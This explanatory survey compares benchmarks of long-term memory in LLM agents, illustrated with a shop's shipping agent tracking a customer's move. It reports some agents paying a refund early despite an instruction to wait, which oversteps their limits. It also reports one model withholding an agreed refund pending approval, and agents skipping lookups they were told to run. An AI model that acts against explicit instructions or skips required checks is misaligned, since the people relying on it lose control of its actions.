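The forgetting questions come from the FactConsolidation dataset. It pairs a true statement with a later, altered one, for example that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and then that Thomas Kyd did. Every statement has a serial number, and the instructions explain that a higher number means a newer fact. According to *MoM* (2026), the shortest history has 455 statements and the longest 18,332, and later statements overwrite more than half of the facts at least once. Half of the 800 questions need one fact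 and half need a chain of several (*Contract Memory Compiler*, 2026), for example to find where a certain person's spouse died.

The chained questions are much harder. Given as much of the history as fits in its window, GPT-5-mini answered 78% of the single-fact questions and 28% of the chained ones. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 80% of the chained questions from a 6,000-token history but 14% from a 32,000-token one, so the questions are answerable, but the model fails on most of them when the history is longer.

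*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports a higher result with a method in which a model lists candidate answers from the retrieved text and a separate step applies the rule for choosing among them. On the longest history, this method correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions and 27% of chained ones with GPT-4o-mini, and 93% and 41% with GPT-4o. It brought no gain on LongMemEval, so it may help only when facts have clear version numbers.

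One peer reviewer called selective forgetting a "boutique, somewhat fabricated" task. Hu and colleagues replied that every long-term memory has to discard outdated information, and that natural histories of more than 100,000 tokens with exact labels for what to forget are very hard to build. The shop's case is easier than the dataset in one way, because the customer writes "I've moved", a clue that the numbered statements don't give. But it is also harder, because the shop's messages don't come as clean pairs of old and new facts, and a later message about an address may concern a different order.

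### Revision

To test revision, the tester continues the conversation and asks for the current value, the former one and the date of the change.

| The customer writes | The tester asks | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I've moved. Please send the lamp to 8 Harbour Road." | Where should the lamp go? | 8 Harbour Road |
| | Is it still going to Mill Lane? | No, to 8 Harbour Road |
| | Which address did the shop have before? | 12 Mill Lane |
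| | When did the customer report the change? | Thursday |
| "Please send the vase to my sister at 3 Orchard Way." | Where should the lamp go? | 8 Harbour Road |
| "Sorry, I mistyped. It's 18 Harbour Road." | Where should the lamp go? | 18 Harbour Road |
| | Has the customer ever lived at number 8? | No, that was a typing error |

The test includes the last two messages because the newest address is not always the right replacement, as the earlier example of a gift for the sister showed. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a state that has changed, a mistake that the user corrects, and two values that are both valid in different circumstances. A system that treats a correction as a change would wrongly report that the customer once lived at number 8.

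Questions about a fact's former values can reveal systems that overwrite old values. MEME tests whether a system can give the full sequence of values that a fact has had. In the tests by Bao and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG and a memory system called EMem each gave 87% of these sequences correctly, while Mem0 gave 57% and MemU 23%.

#### When the reader sees both versions

Retrieving the new fact is not enough if the old one is retrieved with it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* with 74 FactConsolidation questions whose answer had changed once. They gave the model four statements, the new fact and three unrelated ones. Then they replaced one unrelated statement with the old fact and changed nothing else.

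Both models answered every question correctly when the old fact was absent. When it was present, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 errors, the models gave the old value, even though the instructions explained that higher numbers replace lower ones.

These are small open-weight models, and stronger readers may well be better at resisting the old values. Those values are also often true in the real world, so a model that answers "Pierre Beaumarchais" could be drawing on its training as much as on the old statement. That wouldn't happen with a private delivery address. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tests with unfamiliar names. Still, the result is a reason to keep retired addresses out of ordinary search results. Testers should also record whether the new fact reached the reader, whether the old one did too, and which one the reader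 used.

#### When old memories are worse than none

Outdated memories can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated an agent that chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tool worked. Partway through, the right tool changes without notice. They ran 50 simulations of 160 tasks each. While the change was in full effect, the success rates were:

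| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Keeps everything | 0.210 |
| Newest success replaces the old one | 0.210 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted memories | 0.950 |

Replacing old entries didn't help in this test because the system stored only successes. After the change, the old tool kept failing, so there was no new success to overwrite the old entry.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when memory does harm. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit it gets from memories that are still right. Memory makes the agent worse when

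$$\xi\eta>b$$

If the shipping agent retrieves an old address for 40% of orders and uses it half the time, it sends 20% of orders to the wrong place. Memory is then worth having only if it prevents errors on more than 20% of orders.

The agents in these simulations were fixed programs, so the results follow from the rules and can't be used to predict how a language model would behave. In a similar test with changing user preferences, an agent that kept everything scored 0.138 and one with no memory scored 0.837. TEPA's best version scored 0.872, so even memory that worked added little.

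With a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, keeping everything scored 58% on FactConsolidation's shortest single-fact set. TEPA and a simple rule of keeping the newest value both scored 89%, so the simple rule seems to be enough for facts that people state outright. TEPA answered nothing correctly on the longest history, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to choosing the wrong text from a very long record. TEPA's retirement rule also requires several contradicting outcomes in the simulations. That suits a tool that fails occasionally, but the shop should act on a single clear message about a move.

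### Dependence

Some facts hold only because another fact does. Suppose that on Monday the customer also writes two things. The neighbor at number 14 takes parcels when nobody is home. And the shop should use the courier Northline, but switch to Quayside if the customer ever moves to the harbor, where Northline doesn't deliver. On Thursday the customer reports the new address and nothing else. On Friday the tester asks:

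- Which courier should take the lamp? The answer is Quayside. Nobody has said so since the move, but Monday's rule and Thursday's address together imply it.
- Who takes parcels when the customer is out? The shop doesn't know anymore, and the agent should ask.

On Wednesday the right answers were Northline and the neighbor at number 14.

MEME calls the first kind of question Cascade and the second Absence. A language model wrote its conversations, of about 35,000 tokens, from two predefined networks of linked facts, one about a person's life and one about a software project. In one example, a user's medication depends on a health condition, and the user says in advance which drug to switch to if the condition changes. The drug names are invented, so a model can't answer from its training. The other four tasks test exact recall, combining facts from several sessions, tracking a changing value,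 and deletion. Six memory and retrieval systems using GPT-4.1-mini averaged 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence.

#### Where the failure lies

Bao and colleagues ran MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader model. They gave the model the relevant messages alone, the whole history, or what a search or a memory system supplied. The last column gives the highest score among seven memory systems on each task, and the top system is not the same for every task.

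| Task | Relevant messages only | Whole history | RAW-RAG | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Combining facts | 63 | 59 | 21 | 36 |
| Tracking | 92 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Deletion | 86 | 63 | 29 | 48 |
| Cascade | 82 | 48 | 4 | 9 |
| Absence | 92 | 24 | 18 | 20 |

On Cascade, the model missed about 18% of the questions even when given exactly the relevant messages. Its accuracy fell another 34 points when it was given the whole history, which still included every relevant message, and 44 more when search results replaced the history. Search therefore caused this model's largest loss, followed by irrelevant text. The seven memory systems did hardly better than RAW-RAG, so building a structured store didn't solve the problem.

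The search fails because the question resembles the wrong message. "Which courier should take the lamp?" matches Monday's message, which names Northline and contains the rule, but has little in common with "I've moved to 8 Harbour Road", which determines the answer.

A weak reader, by contrast, fails because it doesn't apply the rule even when it has it, and better search can't fix that. Given only the relevant messages, Qwen3.5-35B answered about 40% of Cascade questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini almost none. The Absence figures are less certain than the others because they appear to be based on 130 questions, probably including ten that MEME's developers later withdrew for having the wrong answer marked as correct.

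MEME had found the same two failures by tracing individual questions. With keyword search, Graphiti and two file-based systems, the message about the change didn't reach the answering model. With embedding search and Mem0, the model received the message but still gave the old value. Retrieving more text didn't raise Cascade scores. With 20 or 40 results, the model was given both the rule and the change in 45% of the Cascade failures.

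They then told the reader to find the rule, check whether its condition had changed, and state the value. On 20 of the histories, the Cascade score rose to 34% with embedding search and 12% with Mem0. The systems whose search had missed the change gained at most 16 points. This prompt tells the reader the method the benchmark is meant to test, and using it for every question cut exact recall with embedding search from 95% to 55%.

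The most effective change was to do the reasoning when notes are written. In a system that keeps all its notes in a single text file, Claude Opus 4.7 recorded which facts depended on which, and when a change arrived it looked up the dependent notes and rewrote them. Scores reached 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence, compared with 60% and 80% when the same reader model received only the relevant facts. Using Opus 4.7 cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini ($1.52 per history against $0.065), and scores for exact recall and tracking fell. Opus 4.7 didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti, because both break messages into short facts and lose wording such as "if I ever move".

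A shop can avoid much of this if it knows that the courier depends on the address. Ordinary software can then choose the courier from the current address each time, so there is no stored choice to go out of date.

#### When nobody states the rule

Customers seldom explain what depends on what. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one invalid without mentioning it. In half of them both messages concern the same thing, for example a user who lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half the effect is indirect, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Each scenario has three questions:

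- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- Can you suggest how to commute this week?

The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall when given the long history, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Questions that assumed the outdated fact were the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of the direct changes when asked outright but rejected the false assumption in only 30%. For indirect changes, the figures were 69% and 14%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The shop's test would therefore ask for the customer's address and also ask, "Since the customer lives on Mill Lane, can the morning driver take the lamp?"

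Five existing memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5% and 18%. The best, LightMem, had the new message among its top 20 search results for 77.5% of questions of the first two kinds, but rarely acted on it. When new information arrived, LightMem's search found the old memory 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues also built CUPMem, which decides when it writes to memory whether each affected memory is still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. It scored 68% with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% alone. It rejected at least 75% of the false assumptions. On the practical questions, such as planning a commute, it scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Its developers also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

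Some of STALE's indirect cases rest on debatable inferences. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved away. A careful assistant might first ask whether the user has moved. If a shop's assistant guesses wrong, a parcel goes to the wrong house, so the shop's tests should count asking the customer as correct whenever the evidence is indirect.

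### Deletion

Suppose the customer asks the shop to erase the Mill Lane address altogether. The tester then asks:

- What was this customer's previous address? The shop has no earlier address on record.
- Which customers have lived on Mill Lane? The list should leave this customer out.
- What do we know about this customer? The summary should mention neither Mill Lane nor the neighbor at number 14, because the neighbor's note reveals the street.
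- Where does the customer live now? At 8 Harbour Road. A system that erased this too has deleted too much.

Most systems do badly even on direct questions. The six systems in MEME's own tests averaged 17% on deletion. In the table above, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 86% when given the relevant messages, including the request to forget, but 29% with RAW-RAG.

Even if RAW-RAG answered correctly, its log would still hold the original message, and the model would only be leaving it out of the answer. MEME scores only the answer, so it can't distinguish a fact that the system erased from one that it withheld. Many memory systems keep old facts on purpose. TEPA moves retired memories to an archive, and *PACMI* (2026) argues that outdated memories can remain useful as historical records. Keeping an old address is appropriate when a user moves, but not when the user asks the system to erase it. A system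 needs separate operations for updating a fact and erasing it, and the tests should cover both.

#### Whether anyone can verify a deletion

A tester can prove that a deletion failed by asking questions, but not that it worked. If 300 varied questions produce no trace of the address, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions would reveal it. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of question the tester didn't think of.

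Inspecting the store is more direct. The tester can search every file, index, saved version, cached answer and backup for "Mill Lane". This finds raw messages and exact copies but misses a summary that says "used to live two streets from the station".

Deletion is hard when other notes were derived from the deleted memory. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system in which a general memory absorbs a more specific one, and a language model merges the text. If a note about the customer's delivery habits has absorbed the address, deleting the original memory leaves the address in the merged note. If every note lists the messages it came from, the software can find each note that drew on a deleted message and rewrite it without that message. But every merge has to preserve the list, because the software won't find a note whose list omits the deleted message.

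The more certain method is to delete the message from the log, discard everything derived from it and rebuild the memory. Judging by the timings Bao and colleagues reported, rebuilding from a very long conversation takes minutes with RAW-RAG and more than a day with Memora. A separate store for each customer keeps the rebuild small, provided that no agent has copied the address into another store.

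A shop that can't rebuild for every request can test its deletion method on a sample. The tester builds one memory store from a history that contains the address, then deletes the address. The tester builds a second store from the same history without the address. Both stores should give similar answers to the same questions. As in the shuffling test, some answers may differ by chance, so the tester also compares two stores that were both built without the address. If the first pair differs more than this second pair, that suggests something remains after deletion. The test covers only the questions asked, but it can catch traces that a search for the street name would miss.

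The request can also undo the deletion. If the customer writes "Please forget that I lived at 12 Mill Lane" and the shop logs that message, the address is back in the memory store.

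## Testing whether an agent acts on what it remembers

Most of the tests in the last section end with a question about the past, such as where the lamp should go. The shipping agent's job is to print a label, and it could answer every such question correctly and still print Mill Lane on the label.

A recall question about an address makes clear what to look for, so it tests only whether the agent can find the address and choose the current one. An instruction such as "Please send out today's orders" doesn't mention the address, the move or the conversation on Thursday, so the agent also has to notice that it needs the address and enter it in the label tool.

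*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) counts cases where an assistant could recall something when asked but left it unused when a task called for it. These made up 21% to 27% of cases for six memory systems, and 11% to 16% for models that received the full history. One system, EverMemOS, ranked third on recall and tenth on use. The search failed to retrieve 36% of the memories that the systems left unused, because the task gave it fewer cues than a direct question would. The rest reached the model, which didn't apply them.

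### Building a task that needs the memory

To test use, a tester needs a task that the agent can complete only by remembering. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built a benchmark of such tasks called MERIT. An agent works through groups of four to six sessions about the same people and orders, and each session has its own purpose:

- In a planting session, the user states a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet.
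- In the hardest groups, a later session revises the fact.
- In a probe session, the user asks for something that requires the fact without repeating it, and the agent has to call a tool with the right value.
- Other sessions need no memory at all, and show whether the agent can do this kind of work.

In the shop's version, the tester would give the customer's address as Mill Lane on Monday and change it to 8 Harbour Road on Thursday. On Friday the tester would open a new session with the shipping agent and write, "Please print the label for this customer's lamp." The agent would pass if the shop's database then contained a label for 8 Harbour Road.

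The test doesn't measure memory if the agent can find the address another way, such as by using an ordinary tool to look it up in the order record. MERIT therefore checks for leaks automatically. The software that generates each group of sessions confirms that the needed value appears nowhere in the probe session's inputs or the starting database. It also keeps each value unique within the group, because in early versions a value from one task sometimes revealed the answer to another.

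Agents can also spoil the test by acting too early. In early runs, some agents paid the refund during the planting session despite the instruction to wait. The refund was already in the database when the probe session began, so these agents seemed to succeed. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the database check was false when the probe session started and true when it ended. In 9,940 sessions, they found 22 probes in which the check was already true at the start, and they counted all of them as failures.

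*DolphinBench* (2026) runs each task twice with the relevant past messages and twice without them, and keeps the task only if the agent passes both runs with the messages and fails both without. This removes tasks that the agent can pass by guessing, such as one where the remembered preference is the obvious choice, and tasks that are too hard for it even with the right messages. The result depends on the agent, though, since a stronger one might guess what the first could not. *DolphinBench* also leaves phrases such as "the way I usually do it" out of its requests, because they would reveal that a stored preference exists.

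MERIT's leak check seems to work. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session, across three settings (customer support, computer operations and personal assistance) and three levels of difficulty. It completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no memory, so its failures on the dependent tasks were due to the missing facts.

### Acting on a fact that has changed

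Mishra and Mishra then gave the agent different kinds of memory. In the easiest groups of tasks, the agent needs one fact. In the middle groups it has to combine several, and in the hardest it needs the latest value of a fact that the user revised. The table shows the percentage of the hardest tasks that the agent completed in the pilot study.

| Memory | Customer support | Computer operations | Personal assistant |
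|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search over past sessions | 70 | 35 | 45 |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 95 | 75 | 100 |

With full transcripts of all earlier sessions, the agent completed 95% to 100% of tasks. With the fact store and embedding search combined, it completed 50% to 80%, fewer than with the fact store alone, because the search retrieved old values that the fact store had removed.

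With embedding search, most failures happened after the correct value had been retrieved. The retrieved text contained the correct, latest value in 55 tasks, but the agent did not act on it in 25 of them (45%). The search probably missed the value in only about five tasks, since all the scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 tasks per setting and 60 in all. In the session records, the agent sometimes used the old value, sometimes averaged the old and new values, and sometimes asked the user.

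The 45% is probably a little too high because software checked whether the agent had used a value by searching its tool calls for that exact text. A person who checked 100 cases reached the same result as the software in 93. In the other seven, the software had missed a value that the agent wrote in a different format.

These results seem to contradict the recall benchmarks, on which plain retrieval did as well as systems that revise their memories. One difference is that RAW-RAG shows the model the date of every message, whereas Mishra and Mishra note that MERIT's agent had no dates or sources to help it choose between the old value and the new one. MERIT didn't test embedding search with dates, so it doesn't show how much of the gap dates would close. A shop that relies on retrieval should at least include them.

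Results with embedding search also varied widely between runs. When Mishra and Mishra repeated the customer-support tasks with three different sets of generated data, GPT-4.1-mini with embedding search completed 45%, 90% and 75% of them. Across three models and three settings, completion rates ranged from 30% to 95% with embedding search, 80% to 100% with the rewritten summary, and 70% to 100% with the fact store. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model that they tried only on customer support, completed 75% with embedding search and 100% with either the summary or the fact store.

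The quality of the implementation mattered as much as the type of memory. With a first version of the summary, which cut off old text, the agent completed between 0% and 15% of the hardest tasks. In computer operations, the fact store's score on tasks that combine facts fell from 100% to 40% when a general-purpose language model replaced hand-written extraction rules. The table compares only one version of each design, and a badly built fact store could easily do worse than good retrieval.

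A low score can also mean that the agent was careful. With full transcripts, the three main models completed all the customer-support tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75%. It quoted the agreed refund correctly but asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying it, because the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had asserted. A customer who raises the refund from one session to the next looks like someone attempting fraud, so a shop may want this behavior. Testers should therefore run each model with the full transcript first and judge its memory scores relative to that result.

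### Success gained per dollar

MERIT also counts what each memory costs, including the model calls that write and search it. Mishra and Mishra divide the gain in success by the extra cost:

$$\text{gain per dollar}=\frac{S_m-S_0}{C_m-C_0}$$

S is the share of dependent tasks completed and C is the average cost of a session, with memory (m) and without it (0). On single-fact tasks in customer support, the fact store raised success from 0 to 1 and the cost from $0.00046 to $0.00066, a gain of 4,839 successes per dollar when calculated from unrounded costs. Supplying full transcripts cost $0.00126 per session and gained between 1,222 and 1,741 successes per dollar across the three settings. The best memory in each setting gained 2.7 to 3.9 times as many.

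The inverse of the fraction is the value a completed task must have for the memory to pay for itself, which is about $0.0002 for the fact store and about $0.0008 for full transcripts. A correctly delivered parcel is worth more than that to the shop, so either memory would pay for itself.

Choosing by this ratio can also lead to the wrong design. In computer operations, embedding search had the best gain per dollar on single-fact tasks, 6,629, but it completed only 35% of the tasks with revised facts. If sending a lamp to an old address costs the shop $10, raising success from 95% to 100% saves 50 cents per order, hundreds of times more than the cost of any of these memories. The shop should first pick the designs that make the fewest costly mistakes and then compare their prices.

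### Rules and habits that the request never mentions

In MERIT's probe sessions, the agent can often tell that it is missing information, because the refund tool requires an amount. Other memories are easier to overlook. Suppose a customer once mentioned, while complaining about a late parcel, that glass should always be packed in a double box. When the shipping agent packs that customer's next vase, nothing in the order prompts it to search for packing rules, and the parcel will look complete without the second box.

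*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests for this case and runs them on a deliberately simple system called BRIDGE. BRIDGE cuts the history into blocks of at most 2,000 tokens, usually one per session, and a model writes a note about each block. For each request, it searches the notes and the original text by keywords and embeddings and merges the results. The model that answers gets the ten best blocks in date order, three as original text and seven as notes. BRIDGE has no graph and never retires an old fact.

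On recall benchmarks, BRIDGE did about as well as published systems that used the same reader model. It came 1.4 points behind the best of them on LongMemEval-S, within the margin of error. On EverMemBench it beat MemOS, the strongest of the other memory systems, by about six points. On BEAM it scored 0.370 and LIGHT 0.345, but that lead came entirely from putting events in order. With that ability excluded, LIGHT led 0.375 to 0.360. The other systems' scores come from their own papers, so the test settings differ. Liu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't distinguish between memory designs.

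They then wrote five tests, or probes, with 20 scenarios each. In one scenario, while discussing an outage, the user says that every public endpoint (an address where a program accepts outside requests) must have rate limiting, a cap on how many requests one sender can make. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The code passes only if it includes rate limiting. A second probe uses a ban instead of a requirement, and a third checks whether the agent still applies the rule after four follow-up messages.

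In the remaining two probes, nobody states the rule, so the agent has to infer it from examples. The history shows the user writing code in a consistent style or handling four incidents with the same five steps, and the agent must then write more code or handle another incident.

The table gives pass rates as percentages. LangMem, like Mem0 and Graphiti, uses a model to extract separate facts. The reader model was GPT-4.1-mini, except in the last column, where GPT-5 read the whole history.

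| Probe | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | GPT-5, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
| Respect a ban | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
| Keep applying a rule | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |
| Follow a style | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| Follow a procedure | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |

LangMem stores a stated rule as a separate item, which makes it easy to notice. BRIDGE's note describes a whole session, so the rule is one remark among many. For the password endpoint, BRIDGE's reader wrote working code and ended with a suggestion to "consider" rate limiting, while LangMem's reader implemented it. But when the user only demonstrates a procedure, LangMem has no statement to extract, whereas BRIDGE's notes preserve the order of the steps.

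#### Moving the rule to the top

BRIDGE retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios, so search did not cause its low score on stated rules. In 12 of its 13 failures, the reader also had the user's original words.

Liu and colleagues then added one model call that picks out up to six standing instructions from the retrieved notes and puts them in a labeled list above the rest of the text. They did not change the search or the store. The pass rate for applying a rule rose from 53% (10 of 19 scored answers) to 95% (18 of 19). An ordinary summary in the same position, which also took one extra call, lowered the rate to 40%.

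The 53% comes from a separate run, so it differs from the 35% in the table. In four other runs, BRIDGE scored between 35% and 50%. The new list also had a heading with an instruction to apply the items, which the summary lacked, so part of the gain may come from the heading. Either way, a shop could try this cheaply by printing each customer's standing instructions at the top of every order, whether or not the order seems to need them.

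#### How far the probes generalize

With 20 scenarios, a single scenario changes the score on a rule probe by five points, and Liu and colleagues don't interpret differences below about 15. The main differences are larger than that and held up in repeated runs. LangMem averaged 79% on applying a rule, compared with 43% for BRIDGE, while BRIDGE averaged 89% on following a procedure, compared with 58% for LangMem. The differences went the same way in scenarios about hospitals, legal work and finance, and with two other reader models.

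Other differences were less stable. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, BRIDGE's lead over the next best system on procedures shrank from 33 points to 4, because that grader passed nearly everything. LangMem's lead on stated rules disappeared when the history was longer and included sessions on topics close to the rule, and both systems scored about 43%. A busy shop's history looks more like this harder version, since most of its conversations are about parcels and packing.

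GPT-5 wrote BRIDGE's histories, so they are probably tidier than real ones. Most runs used GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, as the reader, and a current model might need less help. GPT-5 passed 84% to 95% of the probes when given the whole history, although its prompt also included an instruction to look for applicable rules before answering. The probes score only written answers, whereas MERIT checks whether an agent with tools carries out the work.

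### Locating the failure

As with plain retrieval, a tester can paste the right message into the prompt to see whether the search was at fault. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) adds a step for cases such as an assistant that knows about a user's pollen allergy and still recommends a spring picnic in an open field. If the original message doesn't help, the tester gives the model a plain statement of the fact, which in the shop's case would be "This customer's current address is 8 Harbour Road."

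If the label is now right, the model had the message but couldn't extract the address from it, and a memory system that extracts clear facts could help. If the label is still wrong, the model has the address but doesn't use it, so the shop needs a different prompt, a stronger model, or ordinary software that fills in the address.

### Long chains of linked tasks

In MERIT, an agent needs one or a few remembered facts at a time. Longer projects depend on a growing number of earlier results. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, introduced MemoryArena to test this in February 2026. It has 701 tasks, each a chain of about seven linked subtasks, and every subtask is a separate session:

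- **Shopping (150 tasks).** The agent buys six products in a row, and each has to be compatible with the earlier ones.
- **Travel (270 tasks).** The agent receives a finished trip plan for one person and then plans for five to eight others. One might want dinner with Rebecca on the second day, or a hotel rated higher than hers.
- **Search (221 tasks).** A research question arrives one condition at a time, and the final answer has to meet all of them.
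- **Formal reasoning (60 tasks).** Experts split the main result of a mathematics or physics paper into steps, and each step relies on earlier ones.

The table shows the percentage of whole tasks the agent completed. Every row uses the same small OpenAI model, and only the memory differs. The last two rows are averages, one over four retrieval systems and the other over five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta.

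| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Retrieval systems | 0 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 48 |
| Memory systems | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 33 |

Retrieval did better than the memory systems wherever their scores differed, though there were 20 physics tasks, so a single task changes the physics score by five percentage points. Both retrieval and the memory systems helped on search, where a single subtask can produce over 120,000 tokens of text.

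In one of the shopping tasks, a missing memory led to a wrong purchase. The agent had bought a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount for the television. According to the instructions, compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, which swing out on an arm, and not with low-profile ones. Keyword search returned the compatibility rules but not the earlier purchase, so the agent didn't know which soundbar it had bought and chose a low-profile mount. With the whole history in its context window, the same model chose correctly.

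He, Wang and colleagues contrast these results with recall benchmarks such as LoCoMo, on which they say current systems are nearly perfect. They give no LoCoMo scores for their own agents. The earlier comparison by Bao and colleagues supports their claim for the best systems, which scored about 89% to 94%, but not for Mem0.

#### Why the completion rates are so low

Memory is only part of the reason agents fail these tasks. An agent fails the whole shopping task if its final six products don't fit together, and the agent with the whole history bought the right product 58% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right in about 4% of tasks. He, Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window. It satisfied 89% of the travelers' constraints but completed no travel task.

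To approximate a perfect memory, they also gave the agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short descriptions of how to do the work. Completion rose by 16 points in mathematics, from 26%, but by only 1.6 points in shopping and 5 in travel and search. Most of the failures would therefore remain with any memory system, and the scores reflect planning and reasoning at least as much as memory. A filter like the one in DolphinBench would have removed tasks that the agent fails even with the right information.

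Some search tasks may also be flawed. In one published example, the agent must first identify a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones, a description that fits millions of people. The agent chose Barack Obama, carried that answer through the later subtasks, and gave it as its final answer with 95% confidence. An agent with a better memory would be more likely to keep such an early guess.

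Later studies had similar results. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) reran the benchmark with the same settings for every system. No system completed a travel task, and the only success in 150 shopping tasks came from the agent with the whole history. The rerun could not reproduce the original search scores. It also found that the original paper uses more than one name for its main model and reports 256 search tasks, while the released data has 221. *Harness the Memory* (2026) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The best two designs completed 9 and 8 of the 40 mathematics tasks, and the benchmark's keyword search completed 6.

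The gain from memory at each position in the chain may be more useful than the completion rate. *Leto* (2026) compares the memory system of the same name with an agent that has no memory. In shopping, the gain grew from 1.3 points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. The agent has nothing to remember at the first purchase, so the 1.3 points are a rough estimate of the effect of chance. In search, the gain grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. Leto completed 18% of tasks overall, the most of any system in that comparison.

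### Memories delivered during ordinary work

The tests so far use tasks designed to depend on memory. Many real tasks don't, but a memory system still adds text to the prompt. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined what happens to that text in *Delivered, Not Used*. They ran an agent built on GPT-6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects with automated tests for each repair. The agent went through the full set four times with each of four memory setups (MemGovern, two configurations of Mem0, and TencentDB Agent Memory), for 8,000 attempts in total.

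The agent fixed 73.0% of the bugs without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. The cost per attempt rose by 9% with MemGovern, 38% with Mem0 and 293% with TencentDB.

To find out why nothing changed, a language model read the record of each attempt and checked how the agent used each memory it received. It counted a memory as acted on only if the agent used a specific fact or instruction from it that it couldn't have found earlier in the prompt. Depending on the system, 71.5% to 98.6% of the delivered memories were irrelevant to the bug, and the agent didn't use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Of the 714 memories the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and 213 had an unclear effect.

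The few memories that the agent used were mostly good, but they rarely changed the result. Of the 383 attempts in which a memory helped, 68% were on bugs that the agent also fixed in all four runs without memory. Another 23.2% failed anyway. In one of these, a MemGovern note advised fixing both halves of a fault, and the agent used it to repair one but decided to leave the other alone. The agent recovered and succeeded in five of the 16 attempts with a harmful memory.

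These figures depend on the judgment of the grading model, which was also given the correct repair for each bug. MemGovern's notes come from public discussions of software bugs. Some of those discussions overlap with the ones behind the benchmark's tasks, which could have helped MemGovern. The study can't show whether memory would help on work that needs it, because the agent can fix most of these bugs from the code alone. But it uses a recent model, unlike most studies in this section, and that model also left most of the relevant memories unused.

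*MemDev-Bench* (2026) found more harm. The study took 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory, gave the agent one of five memory systems, and examined the records of the runs that then failed. In 115 failures, a memory had visibly contributed to the wrong decision. The agent tended to reuse an old solution without checking whether it fitted the new task. Sometimes it applied the solution to the wrong component, or kept following it despite evidence against it. The two studies can't be compared directly, because MemDev-Bench included only tasks that the agent already solved reliably, so memory could not raise its success rate.

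### Checking instead of remembering

Sometimes an agent acts on a memory when it should look up the current state. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated restaurant service. Each of its 161 tasks follows earlier sessions with the same customer. The agent has 26 tools for reservations, orders, menus and memberships. It succeeds only if it calls the right tools in the right order, leaves the database in the correct final state, and gives a reply that satisfies the request.

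Each model tried each task three times. The best model, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, succeeded at least once on 78.26% of the tasks and all three times on 47.83%. It completed 77 tasks every time, failed 35 every time, and had mixed results on the other 49. If the shop's shipping agent behaved like this, a single successful test would be poor evidence that the next label would be right.

Most failures came from missing tool calls, most often lookups such as checking a customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues think the agents assumed that customer information from earlier sessions was still current. The instructions had warned them that past context might be stale and told them to verify anything time-sensitive. The scoring is strict, since an agent that skips a lookup fails even if it then makes the right reservation. But skipping lookups would cause real errors whenever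 the information had changed.

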